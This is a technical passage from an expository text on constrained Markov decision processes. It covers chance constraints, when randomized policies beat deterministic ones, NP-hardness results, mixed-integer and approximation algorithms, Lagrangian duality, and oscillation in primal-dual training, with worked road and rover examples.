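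A stationary policy may not be enough, even if it randomizes. In Wagner and colleagues' second example, one action keeps the agent returning to a marked state and the other ends these visits for good. The agent should return forever in as many runs as possible, but the visits must end in at least 90% of runs. As with the machine that can move only once, a stationary policy can't split the runs this way, but an initial lottery that ends the visits with probability 0.9 and continues them forever with probability 0.1 is optimal. Wagner and colleagues prove that a lottery over two randomized stationary policies is always enough for one constraint. If the constraint must hold with probability one, the agent needs no lottery.

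They also give a learning algorithm. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves a linear program for the estimated model. Its shortfall in the objective and its violation of the constraint both vanish in the limit. No algorithm can guarantee this after a finite number of steps, even for the same goals without constraints. For instance, an action may lead to a permanent trap once in a million tries. An agent that keeps using the action forever will almost certainly end up in the trap, but a long record of past steps may show no sign of it.

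### Why averages do not control costly runs

A policy can meet a limit on the average and still break a chance constraint on cumulative cost, as described in the first section. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the operator of a power line measures its overload each day. One policy causes an overload of 4 on 24% of days and none on the others. Another causes an overload of 2.5 every day.

| Policy | Average overload | Days with overload above 3 | Average at most 1? | Above 3 on at most 5% of days? |
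|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on 24% of days | 0.96 | 24% | yes | no |
| 2.5 every day | 2.5 | 0% | no | yes |

A strict enough limit on the average overload does control how often the overload is high. For a nonnegative cost C, Markov's inequality gives Pr(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d, so an average of at most 0.15 guarantees that the overload exceeds 3 on at most 5% of days. But this limit also excludes the second policy, whose average is far above 0.15 even though its overload never exceeds 3.

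As at the double junction, the occupancy measure is not enough to answer the question. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example with one decision. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a steady action, which costs 3, and a gamble, which costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. The total cost should be at most 5.

| After a first cost of 1 | After a first cost of 3 | Expected total | Probability of at most 5 |
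|---|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| gamble | gamble | 5.50 | 0.50 |
| fair coin | fair coin | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| steady | gamble | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| gamble | steady | 5.25 | 0.25 |

In each of the last three rows, the agent takes each action half the time, so all three have the same occupancy measure in the original model. The chance of success depends on whether the agent gambles at the right time. The steady action is certain to succeed with 4 units left but certain to fail with 2, when the gamble succeeds half the time despite its higher average cost.

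### Tracking the remaining budget

The agent can make this distinction if its state includes the remaining budget. The enlarged state is (s,g), where g starts at the full budget and falls by the cost of each step. If g becomes negative, the run has failed. "Total cost at most 5" then means "never enter a failed state", so the chance constraint becomes a safety constraint. The probability of never entering a failed state is linear in the occupancies of the enlarged model.

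Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, used this construction with accumulated rewards instead of costs. They first showed that an agent that only maximizes its probability of reaching a target total never needs to randomize, for the same reason as an agent that only maximizes its expected return. It must track its total so far, but no other information about the past helps.

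When the agent instead optimizes an expected total subject to a probability constraint, it may again need to randomize. In Haase and Kiefer's example, suppose the agent wants the lowest expected cost while staying within a budget of 5 with probability at least 0.6. Only one deterministic policy in the table meets this constraint, and its expected cost is 5.25. The agent can lower the expected cost to 5.10 by always choosing the steady action when it has 4 units left and gambling with probability 0.4 when it has 2 units left. It then stays within budget with probability 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6.

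The random choice occurs at one decision with one particular budget left. More generally, the count of equations and positive unknowns applies to the enlarged model, so with a fixed horizon and one chance constraint, some optimal policy randomizes for at most one combination of time, state and remaining budget. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more flexible form of policy that tosses a biased coin in every state to choose between two candidate actions. Both the candidates and the bias depend on the state.

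### How large the enlarged model can get

With whole-number costs and a budget of 100, the enlarged model has at most 102 copies of each state, one for each remaining amount from 0 to 100 and one for failure. With a budget of a million, it has about a million copies of each state, although the budget takes only seven digits to write. The model's size therefore grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. If a run has 30 steps and step i adds either nothing or 2ⁱ, its total cost can take more than a billion different values.

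Xu and Mannor proved that deciding whether some policy can reach a target total reward with at least a given probability is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely. They reduced from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. Their MDP offers the items one after another. Taking item i, with weight wᵢ, earns its value, but the run survives only with probability 2 to the power −wᵢ. A run that doesn't survive suffers a loss too large to make up. If the agent takes items with total weight w, it survives with probability 2 to the power −w. Some policy therefore reaches V with probability at least 2 to the power −W exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. The policy problem is NP-hard whether or not the policy may randomize, unlike problems with average limits, which become NP-hard only when the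 designer forbids randomization.

Haase and Kiefer strengthened this result. If the agent can never return to a state, deciding whether some policy stays within a budget with a given probability is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the agent can return to states and the requirement may combine several bounds, such as a total of exactly 50, the problem is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. They left open whether the problem is equally hard with a single budget when the agent can return to states.

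Even checking a fixed policy is difficult. If each of 30 steps adds its own cost with probability one half, the probability of staying within the budget is the share of the 2³⁰ subsets of the costs whose sum does not exceed the budget. Haase and Kiefer show that comparing such a probability with a threshold is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

These results concern computing exact answers when the numbers are large. Xu and Mannor also give an approximation that rounds each step's reward down to a point on a grid. The grid spacing has to be ε/T to keep the total error below ε over T steps. For example, with 50 steps and a tolerance of 1 unit, the agent can round each reward down to a multiple of 0.02. Its probability of reaching V is then at least as high as any policy's probability of reaching V + 1. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the largest reward.

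When a limit applies to a long-run average, the policy doesn't need to track a running total, because gains and losses in any finite period don't affect that average. Chatterjee, Komárková and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an investor who maximizes the expected long-run average profit while keeping that average positive with probability at least 0.95. They solve such problems in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The policy may still need both memory and randomization.

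When there are several rewards, Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish between a joint requirement and separate ones. The joint requirement is that all the averages reach their targets together in 95% of runs. Separate requirements are that each average reaches its own target in 95% of runs, so two averages may both reach their targets in only 90%. The separate version is also harder to solve, because the running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of rewards.

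### Learning to stay within a budget

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate the chance of exceeding the budget from samples. It could test each candidate policy separately, but the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (September 2026) showed how to use one set of samples for all of them. They require the discounted total cost of a run to stay within the budget d with probability at least 1 − δ.

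Their method cuts the run off at a step H after which the remaining discounted costs are negligible. It divides the budget into small units, rounds the starting budget down and rounds each cost up, so that rounding errors can only make a policy look less safe. Let q(s,g,h) be the probability of failing by step H from state s at step h with g units left. For a policy that takes action a there,

q(s,g,h) = Σ P(s′|s,a) q(s′,g′,h+1), summed over s′,

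where g′ is the budget left after paying for a. Since the agent doesn't know P, it uses the least favourable probabilities that are consistent with its samples. The resulting q is an upper limit on the true probability of failure. The uncertainty concerns only the transitions of the original model, so the agent can use the same samples for every step, remaining budget and policy.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples that suffices is proportional to

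|S||A| × [ 1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²) ].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. The agent's reward is compared with that of the best policy whose probability of failure, after rounding, is at least a margin ρ below the limit. Lu and Yi also prove that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples in the worst case. The first term in the brackets is the same as for an MDP without constraints. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 4,000, so learning the rewards takes far more data than certifying safety.

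This bound is consistent with the hardness results because it limits the number of samples, not the computing time. Lu and Yi assume a planning oracle, a procedure that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the safety test, and they don't claim that it can run in polynomial time. They also assume that each action can lead to only a few next states. Without a constraint on the length of the run, Wagner and colleagues could guarantee nothing after finitely many steps, whereas discounting here makes rare events in the distant future unimportant.

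Lu and Yi tested the algorithm on a simulated power grid with 14 nodes and a battery. The total overload had to stay within 0.3 with probability at least 0.85. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the algorithm found the best feasible deterministic policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. They compared it with a method that uses Markov's inequality to enforce the requirement, by limiting the average overload to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. That method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with the true probabilities known, its best lottery earned 4.455. This is only about 0.2% lower, so the algorithm's main advantage in this test was that it needed less data.

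The sample bound covers only deterministic policies, but a chance-constrained optimum may require random choices. For randomized policies, Lu and Yi offer a second algorithm that gradually adjusts the policy using sampled runs. It is only guaranteed to come close, on average, to a point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions for an optimum, and such a point may be far from the best policy. The algorithm then tests the policy on fresh runs. With one constraint, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the test takes 2,952 runs. If the policy fails, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved.

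## What it costs to forbid randomization, 2000 to 2026

If the two-road robot may not choose at random, it has to take the slow road and earns 4 instead of 7. Forbidding randomization also makes planning harder. With limits on expected costs, linear programming finds the best randomized policy in polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

### How much reward the ban costs

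The loss can be much larger than 3. Suppose the fast road has a success probability of 0.899, just short of the required 0.90. A robot that takes it 99% of the time meets the requirement and earns 9.94, but a robot that cannot randomize still earns 4. As the shortfall shrinks, the loss approaches 6, the difference between the best and worst policies.

With two limits, the loss can equal that gap. Suppose there are two fast roads, each worth 10. One causes 2 units of tyre wear and the other uses 2 units of battery, and the owner allows an average of 1 unit of each. A robot that chooses between them with a fair coin meets both limits and earns 10. Always taking the same fast road breaks a limit, so the best deterministic policy is the slow road, worth 4. Without the slow road, no deterministic policy would be feasible. A single limit on an expected cost can't rule out every deterministic policy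 while allowing a randomized one, because some deterministic policy always has the lowest expected cost.

With one limit, the loss is small if no single state matters much. As Denardo and colleagues showed, some lottery over at most two deterministic policies is then optimal, and the two differ in only one state. If the optimum needs both, one is feasible and earns R_low, while the other is over budget and earns R_high. The lottery picks the second with some probability q and earns R_low + q(R_high − R_low). The owner can always use the feasible policy alone, so

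loss ≤ q (R_high − R_low).

The difference in brackets comes from changing the action in one state. Suppose the robot passes n different junctions on each trip, and each fast exit adds 6/n to the value and 0.2/n to the expected number of failures, which may be at most 0.1. If n is even, the robot can take the fast exit at half the junctions and lose nothing. If n is odd, it can take the fast exit at only (n − 1)/2 junctions and loses 3/n, which is 3 with one junction and about 0.03 with 101.

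The loss can also be small when the actions form a continuum, such as steering angles. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) trains a policy with random noise and removes the noise at the end. The paper bounds the effect of removing it, and uses that bound to calculate how much data the agent needs for the final policy to be feasible and close to the best deterministic one. This works when the noise serves only for exploration. The two-road robot has no action between its two roads, so without its coin flip it must take the same road every time.

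### The reduction from Hamiltonian cycles

A Hamiltonian cycle in a network of one-way streets is a tour that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete. In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, Feinberg (2000) showed that this problem is a special case of finding an optimal deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) restates the construction.

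Take a network with n nodes. Each node becomes a state, and each street leaving a node becomes an action that leads with certainty to the next node. The agent starts at node 1. A deterministic stationary policy names one street per node, so the agent either returns to node 1 every k steps or never returns. Its discounted number of visits to node 1 is then

1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + … = 1/(1−γᵏ),

or 1 if it never returns. The constraint requires this number to equal 1/(1−γⁿ). With five nodes and γ = 0.9, the required number is 2.44.

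| Steps between visits to node 1 | Discounted visits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.26 |
| 3 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 2.44 |
| never returns | 1 |

Only a policy that returns every five steps meets the constraint. It can't pass through any node twice on the way, because it would repeat the same choice there and never get back to node 1. So it visits all five nodes, and its route is a Hamiltonian cycle. Conversely, any Hamiltonian cycle gives a feasible policy. An algorithm that could always find a feasible deterministic policy would therefore also find Hamiltonian cycles.

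A randomized policy can satisfy the same equation without following a tour. In an example by Eshragh and colleagues, the agent at node 1 goes to node 4 with probability γ² and returns through node 5 three steps after it left. Otherwise it goes to node 2 and then moves between nodes 2 and 3 forever. The expected discounted number of visits to node 1, V, satisfies V = 1 + γ² × γ³ × V, so V = 1/(1−γ⁵), just as for a tour of five nodes. This policy is a corner of the polytope defined by the flow equations and the constraint. Eshragh and colleagues cite a theorem that every corner is either a Hamiltonian cycle or a policy of this kind, which randomizes at exactly one node.

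The problem is hard even in very simple models with no chance in the transitions. Kalinowski and Mohammadian (2019) note in *Feasible bases for a polytope related to the Hamilton cycle problem* that the cycle problem remains NP-complete in planar networks where each node has at most two outgoing streets. Feinberg also proved that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard if the totals combine different discount factors, even when the policy may randomize.

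The reduction relies on stationary policies, since an agent with memory could vary the length of its cycles. But the general problem is still hard when memory is allowed. Suppose each run starts with one of n equally likely parcels, and a robot either leaves the parcel or delivers it, which earns the parcel's value and uses energy in proportion to its weight. Under a limit on expected energy, the best deterministic policy delivers the set of parcels with the highest total value whose total weight stays within a limit. Finding that set is the knapsack problem, and memory doesn't help because each run has only one decision. A robot that may randomize can take parcels in order of value per unit of weight and take the last one with a probability that brings expected energy up to the limit, as in the Neyman–Pearson test.

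### Mixed-integer programs

An exact method for moderate problems is to add yes-or-no unknowns to the linear program. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, gave a mixed-integer program that finds the best stationary deterministic policy, including in problems with several discount factors. With a single discount factor and occupancies that sum to 1, it is enough to add an unknown δ(s,a) for each state and action, with

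x(s,a) ≤ δ(s,a),

Σₐ δ(s,a) = 1 for every state s,

δ(s,a) equal to 0 or 1.

The second line permits one action per state, and the first sets the occupancy of every other action to zero. In the two-road program, choosing the fast road gives x_F = 0.1, but the cost constraint allows at most 0.05, so only the slow road is feasible.

If the δ's may take any value between 0 and 1, they no longer restrict the occupancies, and the program gives the randomized optimum again. A solver can use the reward at this optimum as an upper bound on the reward of any deterministic policy. It then fixes some of the δ's at 0 or 1, solves again, and discards any branch whose bound is below the reward of the best deterministic policy found so far. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

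### Value demands

For nearly 25 years after Feinberg's result, no one knew whether an algorithm could always get close to the best deterministic policy in polynomial time. McMahan (2024) showed in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that one can, for runs of a fixed length H and one constraint. The policies may depend on the history.

The difficulty is again the shared budget, which dynamic programming handles badly. Suppose a robot starts with equal probability from depot A or depot B, and each depot has the fast and the slow road of the original example. Whether the robot can take the fast road from A and stay within the budget depends on which road it would take from B, even though no run includes both depots.

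McMahan reverses the problem and minimizes the cost of reaching a given value. The state becomes a pair (s,v), where v is a value demand, the expected reward that the agent still has to earn from s. Along with its action a, the agent chooses a demand v(s′) for every possible next state, subject to

r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ v, summed over s′.

Once the agent has fixed these demands, it can plan for each next state separately.

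For the two depots, an overall demand of 7 requires (v(A) + v(B))/2 ≥ 7. Demands of 10 at A and 4 at B meet this requirement, with a failure probability of (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. An overall demand of 10 would require the fast road from both depots, with a failure probability of 0.2. The largest demand within the budget of 0.1 is therefore 7, so the robot takes the fast road from A and the slow road from B. It earns as much as it would by flipping a coin, because the starting depot is already random.

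With 100 possible next states and only two possible demands for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and choosing the one with the lowest cost is again a knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm uses the standard dynamic program for this problem, which goes through the next states one at a time. For each partial sum u of the value secured so far, it finds the lowest-cost way to meet the rest of the demand.

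The partial sums can still take too many values, so the algorithm rounds them and the demands down to multiples of

δ = ε/(H(S+1) + 1),

where S is the number of states and ε is the acceptable loss of value. With 10 steps, 20 states and ε = 0.5, the grid spacing is about 0.0024. Rounding can lose up to (S+1)δ at each step, and the H steps and the initial rounding together lose at most ε.

Because the algorithm rounds values and not costs, the policy stays within the budget exactly. The algorithm either reports correctly that no deterministic policy is feasible or returns a feasible one that earns at least V* − ε, where V* is the value of the best deterministic policy. The running time is proportional to

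H⁷ S⁵ A r³/ε³,

where A is the number of actions and r is the largest reward in absolute value. This is polynomial, but doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 128. If rewards are never negative, a grid with geometric spacing guarantees at least (1−ε)V* and depends only on the logarithm of the largest reward.

The guarantee compares the policy only with other deterministic policies. For the original robot with one depot, V* is 4, so no choice of ε recovers the 3 lost by forbidding randomization.

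### Chance constraints and several limits

The method works for any cost that the agent can compute backwards in time, handling next states one at a time at each step. Expected costs have this property. So do limits that must hold in every run, because the agent can replace the sum over next states with a maximum. The method doesn't cover chance constraints on cumulative cost. McMahan's algorithm always returns a feasible policy if one exists, and Xu and Mannor proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard under a chance constraint. Rounding the values doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the constraint.

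Two limits on expected cost can also make it hard to find a deterministic policy. Suppose each run starts with one of several parcels, all equally likely, and the robot puts it in one of two vans. Each van's expected load may be at most half the average parcel weight. Choosing the van by flipping a fair coin meets both limits. A deterministic policy has to divide the parcels into two sets of equal total weight, and deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete.

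McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, covers both cases by allowing the policy to exceed the budget slightly. The state now carries an artificial budget b instead of a value demand. The agent divides b among the possible next states, and for expected costs the rule is

c(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s′) ≤ b, summed over s′.

Because the algorithm rounds the budgets, its policy's cost may exceed the original budget by ε, but the policy earns at least as much as the best policy that respects that budget. For a chance constraint, the probability that the total cost exceeds B + ε is at most δ + ε, where δ is the original limit on the probability of exceeding B. McMahan proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better kind of guarantee unless P = NP. The method handles any fixed number of constraints, even of different types, but its running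 time grows exponentially with that number.

Whether an owner can accept the excess depends on the limit. In the two-road problem, a tolerance of 0.05 changes nothing, because it raises the limit from 0.1 to only 0.15 and the fast road fails with probability 0.2. A tolerance of 0.1 would permit the fast road on every trip, with twice the failures the owner wanted to allow.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar method for discounted problems. Each history has a list of target values, and the agent assigns new targets to the histories that can follow. Suppose the targets at each history are within ξ of the immediate rewards and costs plus the discounted later targets. Then the error at a history is at most ξ plus γ times the largest error at the histories that can follow it. The total error is therefore at most ξ/(1−γ), which is 10ξ when γ = 0.9.

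### When the state can serve as the coin

The robot with two depots did not need to randomize because its starting point varied. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) proved a general result of this kind for atomless MDPs, in which no single state has positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next state after any action. A position measured with unlimited precision can have this property. In a discounted atomless MDP with bounded rewards, every policy can be replaced by a deterministic stationary policy with exactly the same expected totals, however many totals there are. Replacing a randomized policy in this way is called purification.

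The one-step case goes back to Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz around 1950. Suppose the robot reads a thermometer before choosing a road, and every exact temperature has probability zero. A deterministic policy is then a set of temperatures at which the robot takes the fast road. As this set grows, the expected value and the failure probability change without jumps. By Lyapunov's convexity theorem, the pairs of expected value and failure probability from all such sets form a convex region, so any mixture of two deterministic policies has the same expected value and failure probability as some deterministic policy.

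Over many steps, changing the action in some states also changes how often the agent visits the others. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that one deterministic policy can still turn gradually into another through deterministic policies alone. With only one total, the possible values therefore form an interval, which is convex. They extend this to several totals by induction on their number. Their earlier results had allowed the deterministic policy to change with time, and the new proof removes that dependence.

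The argument fails in the two-road example because the change can't be gradual. The depot is a single state with probability 1, so the robot has to switch from the slow road to the fast road all at once, and its success probability jumps from 1.00 to 0.80. Adding the thermometer reading to the state fixes this. If the robot takes the fast road whenever the temperature is below its median, it earns 7 and succeeds with probability 0.90, provided that the temperature doesn't affect the roads.

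A real thermometer has finitely many readings, but this matters little if there are many. With 1,001 equally likely readings, the robot takes the fast road at 500 of them and loses only 0.003. The policy is deterministic in the mathematical sense, though an onlooker who can't see the thermometer would find it as unpredictable as a coin flip.

Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, extend the result to unbounded rewards, which are common in models of consumption and investment. They first prove that an optimal stationary policy exists, which may be randomized, and then replace it with a deterministic one.

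### Constraints that apply again at every history

Another way to obtain a deterministic optimum is to tighten the constraint. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that see their surroundings only through noisy observations. They require that after every history h of t steps

(expected cost so far) + γᵗ × (expected later cost) ≤ budget.

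If any policy satisfies this constraint, some optimal policy is deterministic, although it may use the whole history. To prove this, take an optimal policy that randomizes after some history, and split it into several policies, each of which always takes one of the possible actions there. Different actions lead to different histories, and the constraint has to hold after each of them, so each of the new policies satisfies it. The one with the highest reward does at least as well as the original policy. Repeating this at every history removes all the randomness.

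In the two-road problem, splitting the policy doesn't work under the ordinary constraint, because one of the two parts is the fast road, which breaks the limit by itself. The recursive constraint also applies after the coin toss, so it rules out choosing the road that way. The optimum is then the slow road, a deterministic policy worth 4. The recursive constraint doesn't recover the loss, because it rules out the policies that did better.

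Ho and colleagues want this stricter behaviour for its own sake. In their main example, a rover can drive through tunnel A, which is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause damage of 10. The expected damage may be at most 5. After an observation that raises the probability of rocks to 0.8, the expected damage is 8. Under the ordinary optimal policy, the rover drives in anyway, because the expected damage is only 2 in the other half of the runs and the average is therefore 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It also results from the failure of Bellman's principle in constrained problems. Forbidding randomization wouldn't prevent it, since the policy is already deterministic. The recursive constraint makes the rover choose tunnel B, which lowers the expected reward from 12 to 10.

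They compared their algorithm with CGCP, an existing method for the ordinary constraint, on several simulated tasks. The middle column gives the share of runs in which CGCP's policy broke the recursive limit. The policies from their algorithm never broke it.

| Task | Reward, ordinary limit | Runs over the recursive limit | Reward, recursive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
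| Larger cave with three tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |
| Sampling 4 rocks | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| Sampling 7 rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| Sampling 8 rocks | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |

The stricter limit reduces the reward by 2% to 39% in these tasks. Some of the difference may come from the search rather than the constraint. When Ho and colleagues made the budget so large that it no longer mattered, their algorithm matched a standard unconstrained planner on the task with 4 rocks. With 7 rocks, it reached a reward of only 14.9 in five minutes, compared with 23.9 for the planner.

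### Equipment that an agent either has or lacks

Randomizing is also useless when the cost of an action doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2006) gives the example of a delivery company that needs a truck for any delivery, a forklift for appliances and a mechanic for repairs. These cost 2, 3 and 4, and the budget is 8, so the company can afford any two but not all three. A policy that delivers appliances once in a thousand runs needs the forklift just as much as one that always delivers them.

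Dolgov and Durfee prove that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal in such problems. Once the company has chosen its equipment, it faces an ordinary unconstrained MDP with the actions that the equipment permits. In the two-road problem, the cost of the fast road is 0.2q, where q is the probability of taking it, so a robot can reduce the cost by taking the road less often. If the fast road instead required a fixed-price permit, the robot would need the permit for any q above zero, and an owner who had paid for it would want the robot to take the fast road every time.

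Banning randomization does not reduce the reward here, but the problem is still NP-complete because the company has to find the right set of equipment. Dolgov and Durfee use a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each piece of equipment. When several agents share the equipment, their program takes minutes to solve problems in which a direct method would have to compare up to 2¹⁰⁰ bundles. They point out that if the limit were on the expected use of equipment instead, the problem would become a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time, and the optimal policies would be randomized.

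## Training with a price on cost, and what the price fails to recover, 2015 to 2026

An owner who lets the robot randomize still has to find the right probabilities. A linear program finds them if the designer knows the transition probabilities and can list all the states. In reinforcement learning, usually neither condition holds, so researchers multiply the cost by a price, subtract the result from the reward, train the agent on the difference, and adjust the price until the constraint holds. This method finds the best achievable value, but the agent's final policy may be far from achieving it.

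### The Lagrangian and strong duality

The problem is again to maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective, with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 as the price per unit of cost:

L(π,λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b).

For a fixed λ, maximizing L is an ordinary MDP with the same combined reward, r − λc, that Beutler and Ross used, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it. The highest achievable score is called the dual function:

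d(λ) = max over π of L(π,λ).

A feasible policy has C(π) − b ≤ 0, so its score L is at least its reward R. Therefore, for every price λ, d(λ) is at least the constrained optimum. The dual problem is to find the price that minimizes d(λ), which gives the tightest upper bound. Strong duality means that this bound equals the constrained optimum.

To see why this holds in a constrained MDP, let P(b) be the highest expected reward within a budget b. A lottery between the best policies for two budgets has the average of their costs and the average of their rewards, so P is concave. If some policy costs strictly less than b (Slater's condition), a straight line touches the curve at b and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ be the slope of that line, which can't be negative because a larger budget never hurts. Every policy then satisfies

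R(π) ≤ P(C(π)) ≤ P(b) + λ (C(π) − b).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π,λ) ≤ P(b) for every policy, so d(λ) ≤ P(b). But d(λ) can't be lower than P(b), so the two are equal.

In the two-road problem, the cost is the probability of failure and b is 0.1. The fast road scores 10 − 0.1λ and the slow road scores 4 + 0.1λ.

| Price λ | Score of the fast road | Score of the slow road | Optimal policies | d(λ) |
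|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | fast road only | 10 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | fast road only | 8 |
| 30 | 7 | 7 | every mixture | 7 |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | slow road only | 8 |

The lowest value of d is 7, which is what the fair coin earns. If the owner instead pays 30 per unit of success probability, the fast road scores 10 + 30 × 0.80 = 34 and the slow road scores 4 + 30 × 1.00 = 34. The right price therefore gives the right value but does not determine the right policy, because every mixture of the two roads also scores 34.

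The reward also no longer depends on the required success probability. For a requirement p between 0.80 and 1, the lowest value of d is 34 − 30p, always at a price of 30, so an owner who wants 0.81 would train a robot on the same reward as an owner who wants 0.99. In the picture from the first section, the line that touches the curve at the required point runs along the whole segment between the two roads.

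### What "zero duality gap" means for a trained agent

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved strong duality for discounted problems that have continuous states and actions and bounded rewards, and that satisfy Slater's condition. The result isn't obvious, because expected return is not concave in the action probabilities. The proof uses occupancy measures, in which the objective and constraints are linear.

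Paternain and colleagues also covered policies that a neural network represents. If the network can match the action probabilities of any policy in every state, with a total error of at most ε, the value of the dual problem differs from the constrained optimum by at most a constant times ε/(1−γ). The constant depends on the size of the rewards and multipliers. They warn that many networks in use don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent a coin flip between two roads, because it can only spread its choices around a direction somewhere between them.

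Their convergence theorem concerns an algorithm that alternates between finding a nearly optimal policy for the current price and adjusting the price. It bounds how far d(λ) is from the constrained optimum after a given number of adjustments, but it doesn't bound the reward or cost of the agent's policy at that point. In the two-road problem, a price of 29.9 gives d = 7.01, which is 0.01 above the optimum, yet the optimal policy at that price always takes the fast road and fails twice as often as the owner allows. A price of 30.1 also gives d = 7.01, but the optimal policy then always takes the slow road and earns 4.

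Their experiment could hardly have revealed this. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. It learned to use the safe bridge, and the duality gap vanished. Since the unsafe route was shorter, the exactly optimal policy would take it in 1% of runs, but always using the safe bridge is almost as good. With a requirement of 50%, the difference between the two policies would have been much larger.

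Paternain and colleagues conclude that prices and thresholds trace the same set of best trade-offs. For the two roads, this is true only in a weak sense, because the optimum moves along the segment point by point as the threshold changes but jumps from one end to the other as the price changes.

### A game between the policy and the price

Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains the failure by comparing the Lagrangian to a game of rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, every strategy earns her zero on average, including always playing rock. But if she always played rock, Bob could switch to paper and win, and he could exploit any other strategy except picking each move with probability 1/3.

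In the two-road game, one player chooses the probability q of taking the fast road in order to raise L, and the other chooses the price in order to lower it. At a price of 30, every q scores 7. If the robot picked q = 0.6, it would fail in 12% of trips, and the other player could lower L by raising the price. If it picked q = 0.4, the other player could lower L by cutting the price to zero. At q = 0.5 the score is 7 at any price, so a fair coin is the only choice that leaves the other player nothing to gain by changing the price. Training at a fixed price doesn't test for this.

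Primal-dual methods do change the price during training. The agent improves its policy for the current price, and the price rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. For the two roads, the gradients are

rate of change of q = 6 − 0.2λ,

rate of change of λ = 0.2q − 0.1.

Each variable's rate of change depends only on the other variable. If both change continuously at these rates, (q − 0.5)² + (λ − 30)² stays constant, so they circle the solution forever. If they change in simultaneous discrete steps, each step takes them slightly further from the solution, until q reaches 0 or 1.

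A common remedy is to let one variable change much more slowly than the other. Szepesvári simulated this on the smallest possible problem, minimizing a probability x subject to x ≥ 1/2, with step sizes of 1/k for the slow variable and 1/√k for the fast one. When the price was slow, it converged, but x kept swinging between 0 and 1, the two deterministic policies. When x was slow, it settled at 1/2, but the price kept oscillating.

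Szepesvári observes that nearly all papers on two-speed learning for constrained MDPs update the price slowly and the policy quickly, which is the wrong way round for anyone who wants to keep the policy. In the two-road example, a fast policy always stays close to the best response to the current price, which is one road or the other. A slow policy responds to the average of many prices, which can settle at 30. However, convergence was slow even in this small example, and Szepesvári knew of no complete analysis of the slow-policy version.

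### Giving the policy the price as an input

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept the oscillation and use it. Their example is an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, and has a base R₀ between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability in every state is optimal, because it splits the time evenly among the three places.

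No pair of prices leads an agent to this policy. If time in each region is worth less than time at the base, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions. If time in one region is worth more than time anywhere else, the agent stays there forever. If all three are worth the same, every policy is optimal, so the prices don't determine which one to choose.

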